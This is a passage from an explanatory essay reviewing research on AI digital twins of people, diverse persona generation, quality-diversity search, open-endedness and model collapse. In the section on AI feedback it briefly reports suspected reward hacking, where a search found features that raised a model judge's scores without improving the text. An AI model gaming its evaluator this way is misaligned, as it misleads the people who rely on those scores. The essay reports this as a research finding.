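In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about topics ranging from their life story to their views on policing. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

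The second round measured how consistently participants answered. People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect twin would miss some of their answers. In the first results, participants repeated about 81 percent of their survey answers, and the twins matched about 69 percent. Dividing 69 by 81 gives 85 percent, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out is a ratio, not the share of answers that the twins matched.

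Dividing by people's own consistency raises every score, including the score of a program that has no information about anyone. A 2026 version of the study, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, makes it possible to see by how much:

| Source of the predicted answer | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
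| Persona with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column's baseline is the score from always guessing the most common answer, instead of zero. On that scale the twins are further from perfect than they appear from the ratio, but the interview adds far more than the demographic facts, which add almost nothing.

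Richer records also restored some of the missing variety. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 70 percent of the human level with demographic facts to 87 percent with interviews and surveys. The average correlation between pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among people. The demographic personas agreed more often with a model that had no persona (75 percent) than with the people they represented (61 percent). The twins built from the richest records agreed less often with that model (64 percent) than with the people they represented (73 percent). This is the best evidence that more data can restore individual differences.

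Some of the improvement came from retrieving information already in the interviews. They contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For instance, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. The extra data did not help with the economic games, where people had to act instead of describing themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins built from the most data missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, and the demographic personas by 0.27. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but may not show what they do when money is at stake. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

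### The same people in new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. A total of 1,784 of the same people then took part across 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

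Accuracy in this megastudy is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The correlation is calculated across people, separately for each outcome, so it measures whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
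| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the differences between people on a typical outcome. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no persona than to those of the people they imitated.

The twins did better at estimating averages. They missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten randomly chosen people. That could be accurate enough to try out a questionnaire, but it is a poor replacement for a survey of a thousand people.

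The megastudy mostly used GPT-4.1, an older model, which may partly explain its low correlation, though several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. The kind of question probably matters more. Park and colleagues used interviews and survey answers to predict other survey answers, while the megastudy's questions were about unfamiliar situations. In the economic games, which resemble the megastudy's tasks more closely, a newer model and a two-hour interview didn't help either.

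### How an average can outscore a twin

A simulation can score well on predicting people's answers without reproducing any of the differences between them. For example, if five residents rate a plan for a library café from 1 to 7, one simulation might give everyone the average rating, while another gives each resident a different one.

| Resident | Real rating | Same answer for everyone | Varied twins |
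|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tom | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ruth | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Omar | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Lena | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Both simulations miss by 1.2 points on average, a fifth of the six-point range, so both have an accuracy of 0.80. Yet the varied twins have exactly the right spread and a correlation of 0.6 with the real ratings, about three times the megastudy's average. The council could never learn from the uniform answers that Ines dislikes the plan. Similarly, in the 2026 version of Park and colleagues' study, two models trained on participants' answers had the smallest errors in the economic games because they gave nearly everyone the same answer.

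Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared language models with this kind of uniform prediction in four datasets, including the megastudy. Their prediction for each person was the average of other people's answers to the same question. It was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison favors the average, which uses survey answers that anyone hoping to skip the survey wouldn't have. But it shows that high accuracy is not evidence that a model is a good copy of a person.

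To find out why added detail helps so little, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice, roughly four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question and divided what was left into three parts:

- Noise that changed between the two occasions made up 39 percent of the variance.
- A general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people made up 6 percent.
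- Lasting reactions to particular questions made up 55 percent.

For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and like cilantro less. A record describes the person in general, so it is little help in predicting such reactions unless it covers the subject. The twins recovered about a tenth of this third part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent. The twins did much better on ten questions about which policies people supported than on questions on other topics, although the two sets contained about the same amount of lasting variation.

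The records contained some information that the twins did not capture. A simple regression on the same records explained 15.4 percent of the variance around the average answers, compared with 5.3 percent for the twins. But the regression had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to each question.

When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the resulting twins were nearly as varied as the participants but resembled them less individually. The typical spread of the twins' predictions in the megastudy rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human level, but the predictions captured less than half as much of people's reactions to particular questions as before. Even the narrower spread of the untrained twins overstates how much they capture of the differences between people. The best untrained version had a correlation of about 0.23 with people's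 answers and 63 percent of their spread. Dividing 0.23 by 0.63 gives 0.37, so when two twins' answers differ by one point, the answers of the people they represent differ by only a little over a third of a point on average.

Training may teach a model about particular questions more than about people. Another model, trained on 170 experiments, explained 7.6 percent of the variance around the average answers in those experiments but only 0.7 percent in 40 new ones. An ordinary model without this training explained 1.8 percent in the new experiments.

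### A model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model on what people did instead of what they said about themselves. They fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 on records of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Their model, Centaur, predicts each choice from the instructions and the participant's choices so far.

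For people outside the training data, Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64 percent to the choice they made. The figure was 57 percent for psychologists' specialized models and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in a test of logical reasoning, a subject Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

When Centaur played a two-stage task by itself, its runs showed the same range of strategies that people use. Some people repeat whichever choice was just rewarded, others work out how each choice leads to a reward, and many mix the two. This result bears directly on cognitive diversity because it concerns variety in how people decide, which matching their answers alone would not show.

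A later paper, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on how well Centaur behaves when it runs alone. It tested Centaur on a game in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. A program that always repeats a player's last choice would predict most rounds correctly, missing only the switches, but it would never switch when playing alone. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did, but when the models played alone, Centaur never adapted to the change in some games, and Llama came closer to the expected pattern. Namazova and colleagues also found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, so the dispute is unresolved.

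Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the choices and doesn't understand the task. This conclusion goes a little too far, since Centaur did best with the real instructions, and a person's earlier choices are fair evidence about the next one. But continuing a pattern doesn't require a model of how the person thinks. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, makes a similar objection, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

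Centaur is also not a set of twins. Its training data don't follow the same person from one experiment to another, and Binz and colleagues list individual differences among the additions still to be made. The twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur performed worse than the ones built on GPT.

### Past answers, reasoning and change

A digital twin of a person might reproduce the answers they have already given, how they reason about new problems, or how they will change.

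A person's past answers are the easiest to reproduce, and a plain record preserves them without any simulation. Most studies test something close to this by hiding some of a person's answers and predicting them from the rest. Park and colleagues did this with the General Social Survey, and *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) used a panel of Dutch households.

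Fewer studies have tested reasoning on new problems. The megastudy did so only indirectly, by comparing answers, and found that twins were too well informed and too rational. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same with classic tests of biased judgment. In one scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine, but Zhang and Ma reported refusal rates between 0.2 and 9.4 percent for twins built on five models. A twin can thus reproduce a person's opinions and still reason like the model it is built on.

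The most direct test is by Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*. They had 601 people each do several decision tasks, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's behaviour in another. To check that the model was using the individual's record, they replaced it with a stranger's. In tasks about risk and delay, the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual choice fell from about 45 to 42 percent. In tasks about categories and estimates, it barely changed. This suggests that a little of how a person decides carries over from one task to another. The gains were even smaller for kinds of task left out of the training, and in the one task where they checked the spread of performance, the predictions varied less than the human results.

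None of these studies tests whether a twin can predict how its person will change. Park and colleagues retested people after two weeks and treated changed answers as inconsistency, which is reasonable over such a short time. Zhang and Ma came closest, using a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and current events barely improved their predictions, but the models may already have learned about those events in training. A proper test would require building the twins now, questioning the people again in several years, and checking whether the twins' predictions are more accurate than assuming that nobody has changed.

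### Copying a person and replacing the source

A twin needs a person to copy. If Ines's twin were good enough, the library council could consult it about the café instead of Ines, and ask it a thousand questions that she would never have time to answer. But the twin can reproduce her views only because she lived in the town, formed opinions and gave an interview. The council would need to interview her again once she had changed her mind for reasons that aren't in her record, and it would need new interviews to create twins of people born in the town later.

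Twins could therefore match the spread of human answers and its benefits, the first two standards of substitution, long before they could meet the third by continuing to do so without new human input. Current twins don't reliably meet even the first standard, and attempts to correct them also tend to depend on new answers from people. Zhang and Ma adjusted their twins using real answers from part of the sample, which brought the averages closer to the human ones but hardly improved the match on individual questions.

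An archive of twins could supply new variety only if the twins went on to have their own experiences and developed in ways as varied and useful as people do. Whether it would be acceptable to keep the archive and lose the people is a separate, ethical question.

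## Searching for variety on purpose

Some programs search directly for variety rather than copying people as digital twins do. Engineers developed the main methods for simulated robots and small neural networks, and researchers have since applied them to stories, personas and language model training.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

An ordinary search program keeps whatever scores best and looks for improvements nearby. Suppose it rewards a robot in a maze for getting close to the exit. It will favour robots that drive into a dead end beside the exit, and from there every small change looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this deception, and their remedy is to drop the goal altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a robot only for doing something that earlier robots haven't done:

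1. Describe what each candidate did, for example by the place where the robot stopped.
2. Find the most similar behaviours so far, and average their distances from the new one.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest averages, change them slightly at random, and repeat.

Novelty search can score a robot in a maze by the average distance between where it stopped and where its three nearest predecessors stopped. If those distances are 1, 2 and 3 metres, the robot scores 2. If they are 6, 7 and 8 metres, it scores 7, even if it stopped further from the exit. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that an archive of past behaviours can keep the search from revisiting them. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than a search for the goal, in mazes and in teaching a two-legged robot to walk.

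Novelty search ignores quality, and it works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a method that looks for quality and variety together. The user of MAP-Elites chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The features divide all possible robots into the cells of a grid. The program then works as follows:

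1. Generate some random solutions, and measure the score and features of each.
2. Put each solution in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of its solution.
4. Measure the copy. If its cell is empty or holds something worse, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the time or computing budget runs out.

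Suppose the town council wants ideas for the library's opening day. It sorts them by audience (children or adults) and place (indoors, outdoors or online), which gives a grid of six cells, and scores each idea out of 10. Coverage is the share of cells that hold an idea, and total quality is the sum of the scores in the grid.

| Step | New idea | Cell | Score | Result | Coverage | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
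| Start | Puppet show | Children, indoors | 6 | Fills a cell | 17% | 6 |
| Start | Lecture | Adults, indoors | 5 | Fills a cell | 33% | 11 |
| Start | Treasure hunt | Children, outdoors | 4 | Fills a cell | 50% | 15 |
| 1 | Shadow-puppet play, from the puppet show | Children, indoors | 8 | Replaces the puppet show | 50% | 17 |
| 2 | History walk, from the treasure hunt | Adults, outdoors | 5 | Fills a cell | 67% | 22 |
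| 3 | Longer lecture, from the lecture | Adults, indoors | 3 | Discarded | 67% | 22 |
| 4 | Online history map, from the history walk | Adults, online | 7 | Fills a cell | 83% | 29 |

A search that kept only the best idea would have discarded the treasure hunt at the start. But the treasure hunt led to the history walk, which led to the online map, the second-best idea in the grid. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which one search over a whole grid found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, and they suggest this kind of indirect route as one reason.

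Neither coverage nor total quality is enough alone. A grid full of bad ideas has perfect coverage, and two ideas that score 10 have the same total quality as four that score 5. Both measures also depend on how the grid divides ideas. A lecture on local birds and a lecture on tax law share a cell, so the program would keep only one.

### When a model judges kind and quality

A story's mood is hard to measure with a formula, unlike a robot's weight. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge such qualities. In their version of MAP-Elites, they prompt a model to write a new text based on an old one, then use other prompts to classify the text and rate its quality.

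In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five forms, from haiku to hymn, and five tones, from happy to reflective. It also graded each poem from 1 to 10, so the highest possible total for the 25 cells was 250. After 200 poems, the search reached a total of 130, compared with 76 for 200 separate requests for a poem and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one starting poem without building on the results.

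The search still left some cells empty, including those for limericks. It did better when Bradley and colleagues told GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for, but asking for a new poem of a randomly chosen form and tone worked about as well. Mouret and Clune had already said that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a program can move directly to any cell. A user can ask GPT-4 directly for a gloomy limerick, whereas finding a fast robot of a given weight requires a search.

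Much of the benefit may therefore come from planning the kinds first. Farmer (2026), in *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, had a model list 100 themes for a cookbook and then write ten recipes for each. These recipes covered 47.0 percent of the space of meanings that the study measured. Coverage was 35.1 percent when the model saw its earlier titles and was asked for something else, and 13.1 percent with 1,000 separate requests. The average distance between recipes was 0.56 with themes, compared with 0.67 for 168 recipes written by people. The human recipes kept the formatting of the website they came from, which may account for some of that difference.

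Human ratings showed smaller gains from AI feedback than the models' ratings did. Bradley and colleagues, along with some coworkers, rated short opinion pieces and stories without knowing which method had produced them. By their ratings, the search scored 0.772 on a combined measure of quality and variety, and repeated prompting with the same three examples scored 0.767. The raters agreed with the model about a text's kind 83 percent of the time. But among texts the model rated nearly perfect, its scores no longer tracked human ones well. The researchers suspect reward hacking, meaning that the search had found features that raise the model's scores without improving the text.

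Later methods reach more of the grid. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) leave the model unchanged and evolve a block of about 32,000 numbers that steers it. They report 46.4 percent more coverage than the AI-feedback method. They also report that their collections of programs helped testers find 34 percent more edge cases, the unusual inputs on which software tends to fail. This is better evidence that the variety is useful than coverage alone.

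Searches run by a single model can still narrow. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) found that high-scoring runs eventually lost their variety. Measures to prevent this generally made the discoveries more diverse, but on one task they left the average score about the same. *DEI* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the use of one model, whose training data, design and post-training favour certain programs however many copies run in parallel. On this view, a search should use a variety of models as well as a variety of solutions.

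### Evolving a program that writes personas

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) applies deliberate search to synthetic populations. Paglieri and colleagues aim for support coverage, which means representing the range of possible people, whereas most simulations try to get the proportions of typical people right. Coverage matters because a product or policy often fails with an unusual person whom an accurate sample of 100 might not include.

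They search for a program that writes personas, so one search can serve many purposes. The program takes a setting, such as customers of food-delivery apps in London, and some axes, such as diet and budget. It first decides roughly where each persona stands on each axis, then expands each outline into a full description.

To improve this program, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites code, a test scores the new version, and the best versions are rewritten again. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires, each with its own setting and usually two or three axes, and the researchers kept ten for the final test. Each candidate program wrote 25 personas per questionnaire, and a smaller model, Gemma 3, answered the questions as each persona. The researchers then measured the spread of the answers in six ways, including the size of the largest gap between them.

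AlphaEvolve ran ten populations of programs side by side and kept the best program in each population for each measure, up to 60 in all. About every eight hours, it replaced the weakest populations with copies from the strongest. The search took 500 rounds, about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished program takes little computation to run. On the ten reserved questionnaires, the program's personas covered 82 percent of the possible range of answers, compared with 73 percent for personas based on American demographic statistics.

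Those percentages measure the range of answers a questionnaire allows, not the range found among real people. So the researchers compared 100 personas from each source with 1,000 people who had taken the Big Five personality test.

| Source of personas | Share of the human range covered | Personas within human bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 98% |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for high diversity | 54.1% | 100% |
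| Demographic personas | 51.5% | 100% |
| Standard generator, which invents formative memories | 44.0% | 100% |
| Names alone | 28.1% | 100% |

The evolved program's personas covered more of the range of human personalities, and almost none fell outside it. They also matched the proportions of different personalities better than the demographic personas did, although nobody had optimized the program for that. Personas in the other sets clustered around agreeable, stereotypical answers, so covering the extremes also made the evolved population more realistic as a whole. The personas also differed outside questionnaires. After a simulated car crash, those from the comparison methods stayed polite and cooperative even towards a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car, while some of the evolved personas got angry.

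Claude's program is a fairer comparison than the demographic personas because, like the evolved program, it takes the test's axes as an input. The demographic personas came from a fixed collection written without reference to those axes. The evolutionary search gained 8.8 percentage points over Claude's program. The system also had indirect exposure to the Big Five test. No program was tuned on it, but it was one of four real questionnaires that Gemini used as models when it wrote the 50 artificial ones.

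Even the best program missed more than a third of the human range on a test with only five traits. People with the same personality profile also differ in many other ways, as did the two Polish women who shared 31 attributes. The test results are good evidence that deliberate search can widen a simulated population, but they concern only spread, the first standard of substitution. No one has tested whether a council would get any useful warnings from the extra personas.

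### What would count as open-ended

A grid has a fixed number of cells, so a search is finished once it has filled them all. Human science and art don't seem to finish this way. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of the difference.

They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes next. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later item T′ for which

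L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

In other words, something harder to predict always lies ahead. The system is learnable if seeing more items always makes a future item easier to predict, so that for any t′ between t and T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

An open-ended system has to be both novel and learnable. A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because the observer learns that every picture will be static. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new kind of picture, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier pictures don't help the observer predict the next one.

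Hughes and colleagues judged that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended by this definition, because they had learned from a fixed body of data that an observer could eventually learn too. They acknowledged that regular retraining, or new material in the prompt, could change this. Some earlier systems qualified for a while. AdA, an agent that learned games in billions of simulated 3D settings, kept surprising observers for about a month of training before its progress levelled off. POET, which evolved obstacle courses together with agents to run them, would stop producing anything new once its agents could cross every kind of terrain its designers had allowed for.

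Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse would find a series of new aircraft designs novel but could not learn from them. An aerospace student would find them novel and could learn from them, while a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers but deliberately allow any kind, so a system could be open-ended for other machines after people could no longer follow it.

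### A thousand personalities on Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, is the standard example of open-ended search by people. Visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a small neural network that computed a colour for every point. A visitor picked a favourite from a set, the site produced mutated versions of it, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish their results for others to start from. Nobody set a goal, yet the archive came to include faces, insects and cars.

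*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site with a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, in place of the visitors. In each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro started from random pictures or one already in the archive, chose among 15 versions in each of 20 generations, then published and named the result. The researchers had first let the model stop at any point, but it published almost immediately. They ran each experiment for 2,000 sessions and repeated it six times.

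In the basic version, the archives filled with dozens of near copies of a few shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. To add variety, the researchers had another model generate up to 1,000 personality traits and gave Gemini one at random at the start of each session.

They measured the variety of subjects by having Gemini write a one-sentence caption for every picture and turning the captions into embeddings. They then picked 100 widely spaced captions and found the smallest radius at which circles around them would cover all the others. A larger radius means a more varied archive. They measured visual variety the same way, but from the pictures themselves.

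| Who chose the pictures | Variety of subjects | Visual variety |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.692 | 0.612 |
| Gemini, no personality | 0.696 | 0.614 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of its selection steps randomized | 0.717 | 0.638 |
| Gemini with 10 personalities | 0.698 | 0.605 |
| Gemini with 100 personalities | 0.710 | 0.659 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| People | 0.730 | 0.681 |

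With 1,000 personalities, the model matched people on variety of subjects, scoring 0.734 (standard error 0.013) against 0.730 for the human archive. But random choices already score 0.692, only 0.038 below the human archive, so the tie is weak evidence of equal variety. On visual variety, the model closed about three-quarters of the gap between chance and people.

Between 10 and 20 percent of the pictures in the archive with 1,000 personalities were dense grey patterns in which Earle and colleagues could make out nothing. These patterns hardly appeared in the other experiments. Almost any caption could fit them, so they may have raised the score without adding subjects. The researchers suggest captioning each picture several times to see whether the captions agree. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, such patterns could be novel to the captioning model even though an observer could learn little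 from them.

Prompting for difference can also make each simulated visitor more rigid. With only ten personalities, one that sought the dry red of terracotta published a long series of plain red squares. Earle and colleagues suspect that a thousand personalities did better partly because an agent seldom found earlier work that suited its own taste, so it had to start from work that suited another's. Human visitors also built on one another's pictures, but they made bolder leaps. One series of human pictures went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

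Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was more prone to getting stuck refining particular images. The experiment gives some evidence that using many personas widens a search, but little that they already search as people do.

### Training and evolution that reward variety

Some researchers build a preference for variety into post-training itself.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to play several numbered roles. Each prompt goes to the model six times, with the instruction "You are role 1" and so on up to 6. A second model grades the answers for quality. An answer that passes a minimum standard, set by reference to the original model's own answers, also earns a reward for differing from the most similar of the other five:

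variety reward = (1 − cosine similarity to the nearest answer) / 2

An answer gets a reward of 0.05 if its similarity to the nearest other answer is 0.9, and 0.3 if the similarity is 0.4. Answers below the quality standard get no reward for being different, so the model can't be rewarded for writing nonsense. When the researchers removed quality from the reward, the answers became even more varied, but accuracy collapsed when the model played its roles.

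When asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the retrained one gave 40. The average distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48 on requests from the Hivemind study that the researchers had kept out of training. The model's average score on seven tests of general ability also rose, from 62.9 to 73.2 percent. The method helped much less with proposing future scientific papers based on earlier ones. Distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.18, and quality fell slightly.

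The more varied answers can still resemble each other. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

In *ELITEREPLAY*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) try to preserve the variety a model has before reward training. The model's task is to turn a question into a database query, and there are usually several correct solutions. Before training, they run MAP-Elites with the original model and store correct queries that work in different ways. Throughout training, they mix in these queries as examples to imitate, with a weight of 5 percent.

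In 128 attempts per question, the trained model found an average of 9.1 different correct strategies, compared with 6.2 for the best competing method, while both solved about the same share of questions. Replaying a random sample of the original model's correct queries gave 7.4 strategies, so the deliberate search accounts for part of the gain. Timing also mattered, since the model ended up with 3.0 strategies when it studied the archive only before reward training.

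The benefit is clearest when a question is ambiguous. "Employees of a department" could mean the people who work there now or everyone who ever has. On such questions, the method covered both readings 27.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent after ordinary reward training and 14.2 percent for the best competing method. But the original model covered both 37.0 percent of the time, so training with this method still made it less varied. The experiments used one small model and one main kind of task, where a computer can check the answers.

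Variety can also provide evidence about what works. Some programs improve AI agents by repeatedly rewriting the prompts, tools and working procedure around a model. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *The View from Nowhere* that the agents in one such run had between them solved 9 more of 60 programming tasks than the best single agent. Luck may explain some of the nine, since more attempts give more chances of success, but the agents presumably solved others with methods that the best agent lacked.

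Yan and colleagues therefore compare all the agents' attempts at a task before they change any one agent. On one task, 6 of 17 attempts succeeded and 10 submitted nothing. The comparison showed that an agent could finish without checking whether it had produced an answer, so the next version included that check. Agents evolved this way solved 72.1 percent of 200 tasks, compared with 68.9 percent for a method that looked only at the selected parent agents. On a second set of tasks, the scores were 96.7 and 90.8 percent.

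All these agents ran on the same models, so differences in working method can be valuable even without different models. But the better the method worked, the smaller the gap between what the group could do and what its best member could do alone, and on the second set of tasks that gap almost disappeared. When a system can incorporate what its variants discover, it benefits from their variety, and there is then less reason to keep them.

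### Who chooses the axes

All these methods need a way to decide which differences count. In the library example, the council's grid had no axis for accessibility, so a signed performance could have won a place only by beating the idea already in its cell. Bradley and colleagues saw the same problem when they sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero. Many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which a human writer would care about.

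This leads to the main objection to engineered variety, that the machine only fills in a map that people have drawn. A language model can draw the map instead, but it learned what counts as interesting from human writing. Hughes and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps a search away from endless useless novelties. They also note that people could learn from the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, largely because people had invented the game.

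Some programs find their own axes. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) records how often each version of a simulated robot's controller gets into each situation and what it does there. It then computes the few dimensions along which the controllers differ most and uses these as the grid's axes, so nobody has to specify that height or speed matters. The method found varied behaviour in several control tasks, which is good evidence against the claim that people must name every axis. But people still chose the robot, the simulator and what the program could record.

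Learned axes can depend on people in other ways. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) extracts features from an existing collection, finds which ones occur together, and generates new items from that pattern. If people made the collection, the axes reflect what those people happened to vary. Moussa and colleagues go further by having a language model look at some correct queries and list the possible approaches, including ones that no example used, though the model presumably learned those approaches from code that people wrote.

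Finding an axis of variation is also easier than finding a useful one. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a language model to propose features for sorting a robot's movements. According to the paper, features that seem relevant are easy to get, but ones that both widen the search and produce movements that help with a later task are hard to find. The researchers had to restrict the choice of features and try the candidates one by one.

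A more radical approach is to take the axes from a different way of life. The Edge essay that proposed putting AIs on the Moon or in ocean trenches borrows an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who said that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. A lion hunts fast animals through tall grass on four legs, so it would divide the world differently from a creature with hands. The same could be true of an AI on the Moon, but the essay reports no experiment to support this.

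The objection is strongest about where today's axes come from, since almost all of them reflect human choices or human text. But relying on what people have already written and chosen doesn't mean a search needs new people to continue. People also inherit most of their sense of what is interesting and still go beyond it. An AI searching for variety for its own purposes would need a way to tell useful differences from useless ones, but its axes wouldn't have to interest humans.

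Current systems are weakest at meeting that last requirement. A search can safely use strange axes when a program checks the results, but when a model's judgment is the only check, the search can drift towards whatever the model rates highly, as apparently happened with Picbreeder's grey patterns. A better test of the reply would be to let a system choose its own axes, run it for a long time, and then check whether the solutions it kept for being different helped with problems its designers hadn't known about.

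## Machines working without new human input

If people stopped contributing, future models would have to learn from existing human text, machine-written text, and whatever machines could observe for themselves. The third standard of substitution is whether variety and discovery would last under those conditions. Researchers can test parts of this now by training models on model output, letting models talk only to each other, and giving them unsolved research problems.

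### How rare types disappear

Suppose a collection of 100 metaphors for time includes one that compares it to a sandwich. A model learns the exact share of each metaphor and writes 100 new ones, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the 100 mentions a sandwich is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, no later model will produce the sandwich metaphor again, because it is no longer in the training data. The chance that the metaphor disappears within ten generations is about 84 percent.

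The loss in this example comes only from drawing finite samples, since no model favours one metaphor over another. It builds up because each sample starts from the last one. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen metaphors differ falls by 1 percent in each generation, reaching 37 percent of its original level after 100 generations. Eventually only one metaphor is left. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for the equivalent in language models, where a model assigns all its probability to a single token.

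Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 with a *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts that they trained each generation of models on the output of earlier ones, and that the models gradually lost information about the real data. Researchers call this model collapse. It differs from mode collapse, which can happen in a single model trained only on human text.

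### Keeping the human text

The usual reply is that the human data can be kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that error stays below a fixed limit if each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models produced. In the metaphor example, if the original 100 metaphors stay in the collection and each model adds 100 more, the sandwich metaphor can become rarer but can't vanish. Each new batch is also a smaller share of the collection, so it does less damage than the one before. On average, the collection keeps more than 99 percent of its variety however long the process runs.

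That protection is much weaker when models favour some answers, as most chatbots do after post-training. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk and finds that biased estimates make collapse faster. Suppose people compare time to a river 60 percent of the time and to a thief 40 percent. Each model then raises the shares it has learned to the power 1.5 and rescales them, which is a mild version of the sharpening that reward training can cause. Leaving sampling error aside, the results depend on what the next model learns from:

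| Training set | Share of rivers after five generations | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 96% | 100% |
| The human text and all output so far | 69% | Rises slowly towards 100% |
| Half human text, half latest output | 66% | 67% |

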